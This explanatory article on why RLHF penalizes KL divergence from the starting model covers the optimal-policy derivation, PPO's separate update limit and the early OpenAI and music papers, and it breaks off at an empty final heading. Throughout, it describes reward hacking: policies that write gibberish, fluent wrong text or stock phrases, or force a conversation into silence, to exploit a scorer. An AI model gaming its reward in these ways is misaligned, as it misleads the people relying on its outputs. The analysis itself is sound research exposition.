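# Why language-model training penalizes divergence from the starting model: fluent text or a reliable reward model

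## The penalty and the reasons given for it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of any possible response to a prompt. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of ordinary text (pretraining). They then ask people to compare responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model.

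Most versions of the method also subtract from the score an amount that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so practitioners call the subtracted amount the KL penalty. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations still used the penalty as of 2026. However, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that RLHF does not strictly need it and that some recent large training runs leave it out.

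Researchers have given two reasons for the penalty. The first is that it keeps outputs coherent and varied, like the starting model's. A reward for cheerful text, for example, does not measure grammar, so the penalty is needed to preserve it. The second is that it keeps outputs where the reward model's scores remain accurate. The reward model learned from people's comparisons of only certain kinds of responses, so its scores for very different responses are extrapolations. The two reasons are compatible, and several papers give both. But the fluency reason mostly concerns gibberish and repetition, while the reward-model reason also covers readable text that the reward model overrates, and these failures call for penalties of quite different sizes.

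### From comparisons to a reward model

Three papers from OpenAI set the pattern that later work follows. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize articles and Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues focused on summarizing Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained InstructGPT to follow general instructions from customers.

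All three start by collecting human comparisons of responses. Ziegler and colleagues asked a labeler to pick the best of four responses to the same prompt, and Stiennon and colleagues asked for the better of two. Ouyang and colleagues asked for a ranking of four to nine responses and used every pair in it, so a list of nine gave 36 comparisons. The teams preferred comparisons to marks out of ten because Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people could not give consistent absolute scores, and that the scores drifted as labelers got used to the changing outputs.

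The reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number r(x,y). To connect that number with human choices, researchers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out as follows:

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

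When two responses have equal scores, each should be chosen half the time. A lead of one point means that the higher-scoring response should be chosen about 73% of the time, a lead of two points 88%, and four points 98%. Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and each team chose one by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. Ziegler and colleagues also set the scale, so that scores on the starting model's outputs had mean 0 and variance 1.

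The reward model is an estimate from limited and noisy data. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons for each style task. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from some of their labelers, and the models predicted 72.4% of those labelers' choices and 69.6% of the other labelers' choices. The labelers themselves were not much more consistent, agreeing with each other about 73% of the time. These figures apply to the kind of response that labelers saw. Nothing in the training procedure determines the score of a response unlike any in the comparison data.

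### The training objective

The language model now becomes what reinforcement learning calls a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. Write π for the policy in training and ρ for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model it started as. Training repeats a short loop: take a prompt x, let the policy generate a response y, compute a reward for it, and nudge the policy's weights so that well-rewarded responses become more probable. In the notation of Ziegler and colleagues, the reward is

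R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

The logarithm compares how probable the response is under the two models. If the probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero and the policy keeps its full score. If the response is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the policy loses 2.3β points. If the response is less probable under the policy, the term is a small bonus.

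Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model:

KL(π,ρ) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)], summed over all responses y

The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. As Lambert notes, it is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although people often call it one. Exchanging the two models changes its value. The direction used in this formula produces a very large penalty when the policy puts substantial probability on something to which the reference model gives almost none.

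Computing the divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible, but it can be estimated from responses the policy generates. For each one, the policy's log-probability minus the starting model's is an unbiased estimate of the divergence. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so this difference is the sum of the differences at each token, and Ouyang and colleagues accordingly apply the penalty token by token.

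The coefficient β sets how many points of reward are subtracted for each nat of divergence. Its effect depends on the scale of the reward. If somebody doubles every score and leaves β alone, the penalty has half as much weight relative to the reward, so the same β of 0.1 may restrain the model very differently in two projects.

### What the penalty does to the best possible policy

It is possible to write down exactly which policy maximizes this objective. Lambert's derivation goes like this. Maximizing the average of r − β log(π/ρ) is the same as minimizing the average of log(π/ρ) − r/β. Define a new distribution π* by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by whatever total Z makes the results sum to one. Substituting it in, the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π,π*) − log Z. The policy has no influence on log Z, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its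 two arguments coincide. So the optimum is π* itself:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

or, leaving out the prompt and the normalizing total, π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β). Some readers will recognize the shape of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. Any constant added to all the scores cancels out, which is why the arbitrary zero point of the reward model does no harm here.

A small example shows what the formula implies. Suppose that a prompt has just four possible responses.

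| Response | Reference probability | Reward-model score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Fluent but wrong | 0.01 | 4 | −1 |
| Gibberish | 10⁻⁹ | 8 | −5 |

The reward model scores the ordinary and the good response correctly. It overrates the fluent wrong one, perhaps because labelers liked confident prose and didn't check the facts, and it is very wrong about gibberish, which labelers never saw. A score of 8 for gibberish is plausible. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty against an automatic sentiment score, and it reached an average of about +8.0 by writing nonsense.

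Applying the formula at several values of β gives these shares:

| β | Ordinary | Good | Fluent but wrong | Gibberish | Average score | Average true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 89% | 10% | 1% | <0.001% | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 72% | 22% | 6% | <0.001% | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 41% | 34% | 25% | <0.001% | 1.68 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 15% | 82% | 0.02% | 3.60 | −0.52 | 3.6 |
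| 0.2 | <0.001% | <0.001% | 2% | 98% | 7.92 | −4.92 | 20.3 |

At β = 1, the penalty holds gibberish to about one in 700,000 outputs, even though gibberish has the highest score on the list. But the fluent wrong response has risen from 1% to 25% of outputs. At β = 0.5, it reaches 82%, while gibberish is still at 0.02%. Somebody reading samples from that policy would find clean, grammatical text and might conclude that the penalty was working. The text becomes visibly garbled only at β = 0.2.

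The reason is easiest to see in the odds between two responses a and b:

π(a)/π(b) = [ρ(a)/ρ(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

A response overtakes one that was more probable in the reference model when its score is higher by more than β times the log of the ratio between their reference probabilities. The fluent wrong response starts out ten times less probable than the good one, a log ratio of 2.3 nats, and scores two points higher, so it overtakes the good one for any β below about 0.87. Gibberish starts out ten million times less probable than the fluent wrong response, a log ratio of 16 nats, and scores four points higher, so it overtakes the fluent wrong response only when β is below about 0.25.

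Whichever reason is given for the penalty, it blocks gibberish at a much smaller β than it needs to block a fluent exploit. In this example, keeping gibberish under 5% of outputs requires a β of about 0.3. Keeping the fluent wrong response under 5% requires about 2.2, and at that setting the good response has only risen from 10% to 20%. The penalty limits both responses because both are somewhat unusual for the reference model, and it doesn't take their true values into account. The average true value peaks at about 0.46 near β = 1.2, where the fluent wrong response still makes up 16% of outputs. As β decreases further, the score keeps rising while the average true value falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

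I chose these numbers for the example, and a more probable exploit or a reward model that scored the exploit lower would move every threshold. With any numbers, though, how strongly the penalty restrains a response depends only on that response's probability under the reference model. An exploit that the reference model already produces fairly often is therefore under almost no restraint.

Real training also stops short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward in their sentiment experiment by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them with the formula. After 2 million training samples, their policy was still clearly below that estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. The formula therefore describes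 the optimal policy for a given β, but a trained policy's actual divergence has to be measured separately.

### The separate limit inside PPO

All three OpenAI papers optimize the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has its own limit on how much the policy changes. This limit is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, partly because it can also use a KL divergence.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to learn more from each batch of samples. Their algorithm, PPO, collects a batch with the current policy and then takes several gradient steps on it. After a few steps the policy differs from the one that produced the batch, so the estimates become unreliable and further steps can ruin the policy. PPO therefore computes the ratio between each action's new probability and its probability under the policy that generated the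 batch. It then uses clipping to remove any incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. An alternative version subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from the previous policy, and doubles or halves the penalty's coefficient after each update as needed to keep the divergence near a target.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tested these variants on seven simulated robot-control tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With no limit on the updates, the average score was −0.39, worse than random. Clipping reached 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty reached 0.74. In these tasks the simulator computes the reward exactly and the starting policy has nothing worth preserving, so neither the fluency reason nor the reward-model reason applies. Training still needed a limit on each update to stay numerically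 stable.

The limit also doesn't keep a policy near its starting point, because after each update the updated policy becomes the "previous" one and the band moves with it. The style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million samples in batches of 1,024, which comes to nearly 2,000 such updates, and that many small changes can take a policy far from where it started. The KL penalty, by contrast, always measures divergence from the same frozen model. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on modifying PPO, makes the same distinction between the reference model, which anchors the policy to the initial instruction-tuned model, and the previous policy, which generates the current batch and defines the ratio.

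Even where PPO uses a KL divergence, it averages over the outputs of the older policy, which is the opposite direction from the KL penalty. Suppose that, in the example of the four responses above, a policy shifts half of its probability to gibberish and halves everything else. Its divergence from the reference model is 9.7 nats when measured over the policy's own outputs, as in the KL penalty, but only 0.7 when measured over the reference model's outputs. The reference model practically never writes gibberish, so gibberish hardly affects the second average, and a penalty in that form would be a poor guard against it.

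The terminology makes it easy to confuse the bound on each policy update with the penalty for diverging from the frozen reference model. "Trust region" is the established name for the first, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also describes the second as a trust-region penalty. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) writes both as KL penalties, which shows that they are related, but gives each its own coefficient and measures each from a different model.

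In practice, the KL penalty may be the main limit on how far the policy moves. According to an earlier version of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people often run PPO on language models with one gradient step per batch. At that step the policy is still identical to the one that generated the batch, so every probability ratio equals one and clipping never takes effect.

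### How the papers worded the purpose

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work on dialogue and music by Natasha Jaques and others, and they were unusually explicit about its purpose. They say that it acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over many outputs, and that it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. For the style tasks alone, they add that the penalty is part of the definition of the task, because they ask humans about style "but rely on the KL term to encourage coherence and topicality."

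That restriction to the style tasks fits the instructions given to labelers. For the sentiment task, they were asked to choose the most positive and happy continuation, with no mention of whether it should follow from the passage or be coherent. For the summaries, they were asked whether the text makes sense on its own, so the reward model could supply some of the pressure toward coherence in those tasks. In its conclusion, the paper emphasizes fluency, describing the need to keep the policy from diverging too far from natural language. In discussing data collection, however, it warns that a reward model trained on the starting model's outputs will face unfamiliar ones as the policy changes, and proposes gathering new comparisons during training.

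A year later, Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, encouraging the policy to explore and "deterring it from ...", and it keeps the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model saw in training. They no longer listed coherence and topicality. I don't read this as a change of mind, because their paper covers only summaries, and Ziegler and colleagues had never given coherence as a reason for using the penalty on summaries.

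By 2022 the explanation had shortened to a phrase. Ouyang and colleagues add the penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model", and give no other purpose for it where they describe the training. They were also concerned about losing the pretrained model's abilities, because after RLHF their policies did worse than GPT-3, the pretrained model they were built on, on several public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation. They addressed this by adding a different term to the objective, which rewards the policy for assigning high probability to samples of the original pretraining text. Lambert describes this term as a way to maintain textual coherence, so in InstructGPT a separate term served part of the purpose attributed to the KL penalty in the fluency explanation.

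The reference model changed over the same years. In 2019 it was essentially a pretrained model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with additional training on books for the style tasks. In 2020 and 2022 it had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, meaning further training on human-written examples of the desired output. Staying close to the 2019 reference meant staying close to web text or fiction, whereas the later references already produced competent summaries or helpful answers, so a policy could become much more useful before incurring a large penalty. The change also fits the reward-model reason. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model involved outputs of the supervised models, so a policy close to the reference was also close to the reward model's training data.

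The entropy purpose is harder to assign to either fluency or reward-model reliability. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, split the penalty into two parts. Apart from the coefficient, subtracting KL(π,ρ) is the same as adding the average of log ρ(y), which rewards outputs that the reference model finds probable, and the entropy of the policy, which rewards variety. They justify the log ρ term by saying that it favors choices that are "realistic, and likely to be in the batch", where the batch is the fixed set of conversations they learned from. This phrase covers both reasons, since realistic text is fluent and their value estimates had data to support them for text from the batch. They justify the entropy term by saying that dialogue systems tend to collapse into a few dull, repeated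 replies.

Entropy belongs with the fluency reason because people value variety in text for its own sake. It also fits the reward-model reason, because a policy that has collapsed onto one top-scoring response depends entirely on the reward model being right about that response. The exploration motive that Stiennon and colleagues mention comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where Schulman and colleagues recommend an entropy bonus to keep a policy trying new actions. But entropy cannot replace the rest of the penalty. In the four-response example with β = 1, replacing the full penalty with an entropy bonus, which uses no reference model, raises gibberish from about one in 700,000 outputs to 98% of them. Ziegler and colleagues tried the equivalent in their sentiment experiment, and the policy with only an entropy bonus also wrote nonsense.

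Later papers mostly combine the two reasons. Rafailov and colleagues write in a single sentence that the constraint keeps the model near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate, and that it maintains diversity and prevents collapse to single high-reward answers. Among works from 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence* says that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model was trained and where language quality is known to be reasonable. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* cites preserving prior knowledge and mitigating reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists preventing reward hacking, preserving response diversity and keeping the optimization problem well-posed. These summaries are reasonable, but they treat the penalty as having a single benefit, whereas the four-response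 example shows at least two, with different trade-offs.

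## Coherent text when the reward does not ask for it

According to the fluency explanation, the reward specifies only the property developers want to change, and the starting model specifies everything else, including grammar, coherence and some connection to the prompt. The starting model already handles these fairly well because it learned from a large body of human writing. A more accurate reward wouldn't remove the need for the penalty, because a score can measure cheerfulness accurately and still ignore grammar.

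### Melodies and hand-written rules

Ziegler and colleagues drew on earlier work on music, *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016). Jaques and colleagues first trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next step of a melody. At each sixteenth of a bar, the network could play one of 36 pitches, end the current note, or change nothing. It predicted the next step in held-out songs with 92% accuracy, but its own melodies were dull, and about 63% of their notes were in stretches that repeated the same note excessively.

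To correct this, the team wrote a set of rules based on a textbook of eighteenth-century counterpoint. A melody should stay in one key, start on that key's home note, avoid playing a tone more than four times in a row, and follow a large leap with movement in the opposite direction. A program scored melodies by these rules. For example, it subtracted 100 points for each excessively repeated note and added 3 if a melody's highest note occurred only once.

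Rules like these can't replace what the network learned from songs. Jaques and colleagues say that their rules are not exhaustive, strictly necessary or even particularly interesting. A policy trained on the rules alone can do anything that they don't mention, and many worthless melodies satisfy all of them. The network trained on songs, by contrast, gives a probability to every possible next note after any opening, including in situations that no rule covers. In *Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016), a blog post for Google's Magenta music project, Jaques explains that the model should stay "creative" and not learn a simple composition that exploits the rewards.

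Writing rules for good prose is no easier. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) reviews earlier attempts to build fluency into a reward and reports that doing so is "highly non-trivial". Optimizing such a reward can raise the score without making the text more readable or relevant.

Jaques and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of the original network and added its log-probability to the reward:

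reward = log p(next note | melody so far) + (points from the rules)/c

Here p is the frozen network's probability, and the constant c has the same role as β, so a larger c gives the rules less weight. The team trained one version, Q, with this reward. Two others, Ψ and G, also included an entropy term, which makes the penalty a full KL divergence from the frozen network. For comparison, they trained a fourth model on the rules alone.

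The rules-only model moved far from the songs. The average log-probability of its notes under the original network fell to −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.026, or one in 38. This is about what the average would be if the original network gave all 38 options equal probability, and the paper describes it as essentially random with respect to that network's distribution. The notes themselves were not random, since the model had learned the rules. The three other versions all stayed above −3.65 and still learned most of the rules, with excessive repetition falling to 0.03% of notes or less.

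This comparison shows that the rules alone don't preserve what the network learned, but it is weaker evidence that losing it matters. The three other versions were trained to favor notes to which the original network gave high probability, so their higher scores on that measure aren't surprising. A listening test would be more informative, but the one the team ran, with 192 ratings, left out the rules-only model. Listeners preferred all three other versions to the original network, which shows that adding the rules improved the melodies, but not how much worse they would have sounded without the network's contribution.

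Staying close to a reference model also preserves its faults. The G version stayed closest to the original network, and listeners liked it less than Q and Ψ. Its melodies tended to contain sequences of repeated notes, probably because the original network strongly favors repetition. Raising c would have kept all three versions closer to the original, but Jaques and colleagues chose 0.5 because the melodies sounded better to them.

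### Labelers who judged only style

The style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues applied the same division of labor to English prose. The policy received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more. For the descriptiveness task, the instructions told labelers to choose the most vividly descriptive continuation, judging only the quantity and vividness of physical details. As in the sentiment task, the instructions didn't mention whether the continuation had to make sense. A labeler who followed them literally would prefer a list of unconnected colors and smells to a good line of plain dialogue.

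That choice rarely arose, because the starting model wrote all the options in the main version of the experiment, and its continuations were mostly coherent. The comparisons therefore contained little information about coherence, however carefully people made them. The team added one formal rule, which gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation with no period between its 16th and 24th tokens. This roughly ensured that a sentence ended there. They relied on the penalty for diverging from the starting model to preserve everything else that makes a continuation read like part of a book.

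In one published sample, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. The starting model continues with somebody asking, "Hello, can I help you?" The policy trained for positive sentiment keeps the scene and characters and changes only the mood, with the constable smiling and waving them in, "his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales."

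Labelers preferred the trained policy to the starting model 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness, but these votes are poor evidence about coherence. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) points out that they came from the same labelers who had supplied the training data, and that those labelers were judging style. The team's experiment without the penalty provides better evidence.

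### Training with no penalty

For this test, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a classifier, a small network they had trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The reward was the log of the classifier's estimated odds that the text was positive. A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of 8 means odds of about 3,000 to 1.

Without a penalty, the policy reached an average of about +8.0, which corresponds to 99.97% positive. The paper prints two of the policy's continuations for each of three unrelated excerpts. All six are identical, so the policy's output no longer depended on the excerpt. After an exclamation mark, each one reads "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

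When an entropy bonus with a target of 30 nats replaced the penalty, the continuations varied but made no more sense. They strung together words such as "instantly" and "overwhelmingly", the names Liam and Chloe, and the phrase "Love this ride". They also averaged about +8.0.

The entropy bonus didn't help because nonsense can have as much entropy as sensible text. A policy has an entropy of 30 nats if it spreads its probability evenly over about ten trillion continuations. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10¹¹³ different strings of 24 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense, so it is easy to find ten trillion that the classifier scores highly. Entropy depends only on how the probability is spread, so replacing every sensible sentence with a different nonsense string would leave it unchanged.

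The other part of the KL penalty, the log-probability under the reference model, is the only part that contains information about natural language. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes sequences that are likely under the original model as "therefore fluent". The melody experiment is a rough test of keeping this term and dropping the entropy term. The Q version did this, and listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those of Ψ, which had both terms. This is only suggestive because music differs from prose, but both results indicate that the log-probability term is what preserves fluency.

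Later experiments found a similar trade-off with other rewards. *Quark* (2022), which trained a model to produce less toxic text, reports that a KL term gave control over the balance between language quality and reward. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) trained models to continue film reviews positively. Allowing more divergence raised the sentiment score but also raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, often used as a proxy for poor fluency. With no effective limit, the model wrote stock phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. Removing the penalty therefore doesn't always lead to gibberish. In this case the text was still grammatical but had lost its connection to the prompt.

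### A reversed reward

An accident during the work of Ziegler and colleagues separated fluency from everything else that people might want. While reorganizing their code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favored whatever labelers liked least. Reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, because it would also turn the penalty into a bonus for moving away from natural language. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty too. Presumably the two reversals canceled out for the penalty, so the policy was in effect maximizing

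−r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

and was still under pressure to write natural English. The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The policy quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the excerpt was. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

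The penalty worked as designed throughout this episode. It kept the text fluent, and it did nothing to keep the text acceptable.

The penalty also restrains some departures from the reference model much more than others. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the reference model's continuations is sexually explicit. A policy that writes only those continuations, in their original proportions, has a divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, which is less than the 10 nats that the team allowed in its sentiment task. Now suppose that a policy always writes the same string of 24 unrelated words, each of which has a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference model. Its divergence is 24 times as large, about 221 nats, because every word is improbable. An unusual subject is improbable mainly when it first comes up, since a few explicit words make more of them likely.

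*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) reports an experiment in which a policy played a teacher in a conversation and a classifier rewarded it for the sentiment of the student's replies. A base language model wrote the student's part and also served as the reference model. The experiment limited the policy's divergence from the reference model to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. The policy learned to make both sides go silent, because the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. Starting the silence used some of the allowed divergence, but once both sides were silent, further silence was quite probable under the reference model.

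These cases matter for the fluency reason because Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep text on topic as well as coherent. The penalty protects coherence well, since incoherent text adds to the divergence at every word. It is worse at keeping text on topic. The model with the reversed reward wrote fluent English but ignored the subject of every excerpt.

### Whether the classifier was wrong about the gibberish

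Classifier error could also explain the no-penalty samples. The classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, and a string like "sound flowed instantly easily easily" is nothing like a review. The 99.97% probability it assigned to "positive" looks like the sort of error that a network makes far outside its training data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) attributes nonsensical text in general to a language model exploiting imperfections in the reward model. If that happened here, the penalty helped by keeping the policy among texts that the classifier could score reliably, and the experiment supports the reward-model reason at least as much as the fluency reason.

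Much of this objection doesn't apply, because Ziegler and colleagues defined the classifier's score as the true reward, so there was no human opinion for it to misrepresent. Their simulated labeler always chose the continuation with the higher score, and they tested how many of these choices a learned reward model would need. With 20,000 to 60,000, training against the learned model worked nearly as well as training against the classifier directly. A reward model that copied the classifier perfectly would also have given gibberish +8.0, so more accurate reward learning couldn't have prevented the failure. The output was bad because the researchers also wanted coherent English, which the reward didn't include.

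A skeptic could reasonably reply that this settles the matter only by definition. The team designed the classifier to reflect some of the complexity of human judgments, and few people would call that string 99.97% positive. We can't tell from the gibberish alone which of the two explanations is right.

The film-review result is harder to explain as a scoring error. "I highly recommend this movie to all!" is positive, so a classifier that gives it a high score is correct, even though the phrase is useless as a continuation of a review about something else. The melody result is also hard to explain that way, because the reward came from a program that checked explicit rules. Such a program has no training data to stray from, and it counts repeated notes as accurately in a bizarre melody as in a conventional one. The rules-only model moved away from the style of real songs because of what the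 rules left out.

### When labelers judge the whole text

The argument for the penalty as a supplement to the reward depends on how much the reward omits. A sentiment score omits nearly everything, while a comparison of overall quality omits much less. Stiennon and colleagues told their labelers to consider six qualities when comparing summaries, listed roughly in order of importance. The first was capturing the essence of the post, and the second was being reader-friendly and expressing ideas clearly. Labelers who follow these instructions will reject an incoherent summary, and a reward model trained on their choices should give it a low score. If it gets a high score anyway, the reward model has misjudged something that its training data was supposed to cover. According to the reward-model reason, the penalty exists to prevent this.

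Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy that they had deliberately trained too far, to a divergence of about 250 nats. One summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The same misspelling and the plea "pls halp" recur in summaries of unrelated posts. The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, whereas the sentiment policy without a penalty had ignored its prompts completely, so the reward for summaries evidently covered content. The summaries were unclear even though clarity was second on the labelers' list, so an omission in the instructions can't explain the problem. The likelier cause is a reward model that scored unfamiliar writing inaccurately.

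Summarization can also go wrong without any loss of fluency. The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained with the penalty mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Copying made the summaries accurate, and labelers preferred them to summaries written by people. The researchers disagreed, and suspected that labelers in a hurry were treating copied text as a sign of quality. Sentences copied from a news article are as fluent as the article, so a penalty for unnatural language does not prevent copying.

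People still cite fluency as one purpose of the penalty. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists preserving fluency alongside stabilizing results and mitigating reward hacking. The 2025 version of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the penalty with the intuition that the starting model has a style worth staying close to. But for models trained on people's overall preferences, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the penalty solely as a response to the risk that a policy will exploit the reward model's errors.

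## Diverse text and the penalty as a definition of the target

A policy can write coherent, high-scoring text and still lose the variety of the original model, for example by answering every request for a poem about the sea with the same excellent poem. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that plain reward maximization leads to this result even when the reward is perfect. In their view, the penalty and the reward together define the distribution of text that the trained model should produce, so developers would need the penalty even if reward models never made mistakes.

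### Collapse under a perfect reward

Without the penalty, training maximizes the average reward of the policy's outputs. That average is highest only when every output earns the top score, so the best policy gives the highest-scoring response a probability of 1 or, if several tie, divides all the probability among them in any proportions. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from poor exploration and from errors in the reward, because a policy that had tried every possible text and received perfectly accurate scores would still collapse.

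*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* reports a collapse of this kind. The reward was 1 if a text contained the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Endlessly many sentences satisfy this condition, and a second mention earns nothing, yet the trained model lost nearly all its variety and mentioned Paris as often as it could. The argument about averages doesn't quite predict this, since a policy spread over all the sentences that mention Paris would also score 1. The collapse probably happens because, as long as a text might still omit the word, making "Paris" more probable at any position raises the average reward, so training makes it more probable everywhere. Once every text contains the word, repetition doesn't affect the reward, so training has no reason to reverse the change.

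Collapse is clearly bad for poems but less obviously bad for a translation or a summary, where Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that a user may want only the single best output. But they argue that a full distribution also contains information about uncertainty. If a model answers a factual question one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, those frequencies are some evidence of how far to trust it, and reward maximization would turn the 70% into 100%. They add that a model's single most probable output is often poor, and that methods that combine many outputs, for example by taking the most common answer, do better. A reward that measured calibration or the quality of the combined answer could in principle capture both of these practical benefits.

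### The penalized reward as Bayesian inference

To see how the penalty defines a target, shift all the scores by a constant so that none is above zero. This doesn't affect the optimal policy. The quantity exp(r(y)/β) then lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a probability. Imagine a judge who reads a response y and accepts it with that probability. Before the judge decides, the probability of each response is ρ(y), its probability under the reference model. This is the prior. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each response, given that the judge accepted it:

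P(y | accepted) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Z is the share of the reference model's responses that the judge would accept. The posterior, on the left, equals the optimal policy π*. We can sample from it without any training by drawing responses from the reference model and discarding the ones the judge rejects. In the four-response example with β = 1, the judge would accept about one draw in 1,400, and the accepted responses would occur in the proportions already given for the optimal policy.

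Training reaches the same distribution by a different route. The derivation of the optimal policy showed that maximizing the penalized reward means minimizing KL(π,π*) − log Z. Multiplying that quantity by −β gives back the penalized reward:

average reward − β KL(π,ρ) = β log Z − β KL(π,π*)

The policy affects only the last term, so every increase in penalized reward brings the policy closer to the posterior. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the same identity and notes that it also holds within any limited family of policies. If a network can't represent the posterior, its best policy is the one with the smallest KL(π,π*). Statisticians call this way of approximating a posterior variational inference. Of the two divergences in the formula, KL(π,ρ) starts at zero and usually grows during training, while KL(π,π*) should shrink.

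The interpretation is clearest when the reward is the log of a probability. If r is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, the posterior is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A strict rule works similarly. To get a model that never curses, Korbak and colleagues would set the probability of every text with a curse to zero and scale up the rest by the same factor, which preserves their relative probabilities.

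The Bayesian interpretation is harder to justify with an ordinary reward model and a small β. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, a β of 0.1 counts each piece of evidence ten times. If one response scores a point higher than another, the odds that people prefer it are 2.7 to 1. The posterior multiplies the reference odds between the two responses by 2.7 at β = 1, but by about 22,000 at β = 0.1, which is a larger update than a mild majority preference justifies. Bayes' rule therefore explains the form of the objective but not how small β may be, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on such settings.

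They also note that average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π,ρ), which they could not yet explain. The posterior formula gives this relation in the simple case where the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The posterior then raises the average score by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain equals σ√(2 KL). But a policy partway through training need not resemble the posterior for any β, so real training may follow the pattern for another reason.

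### Whether closeness to the original text is a goal

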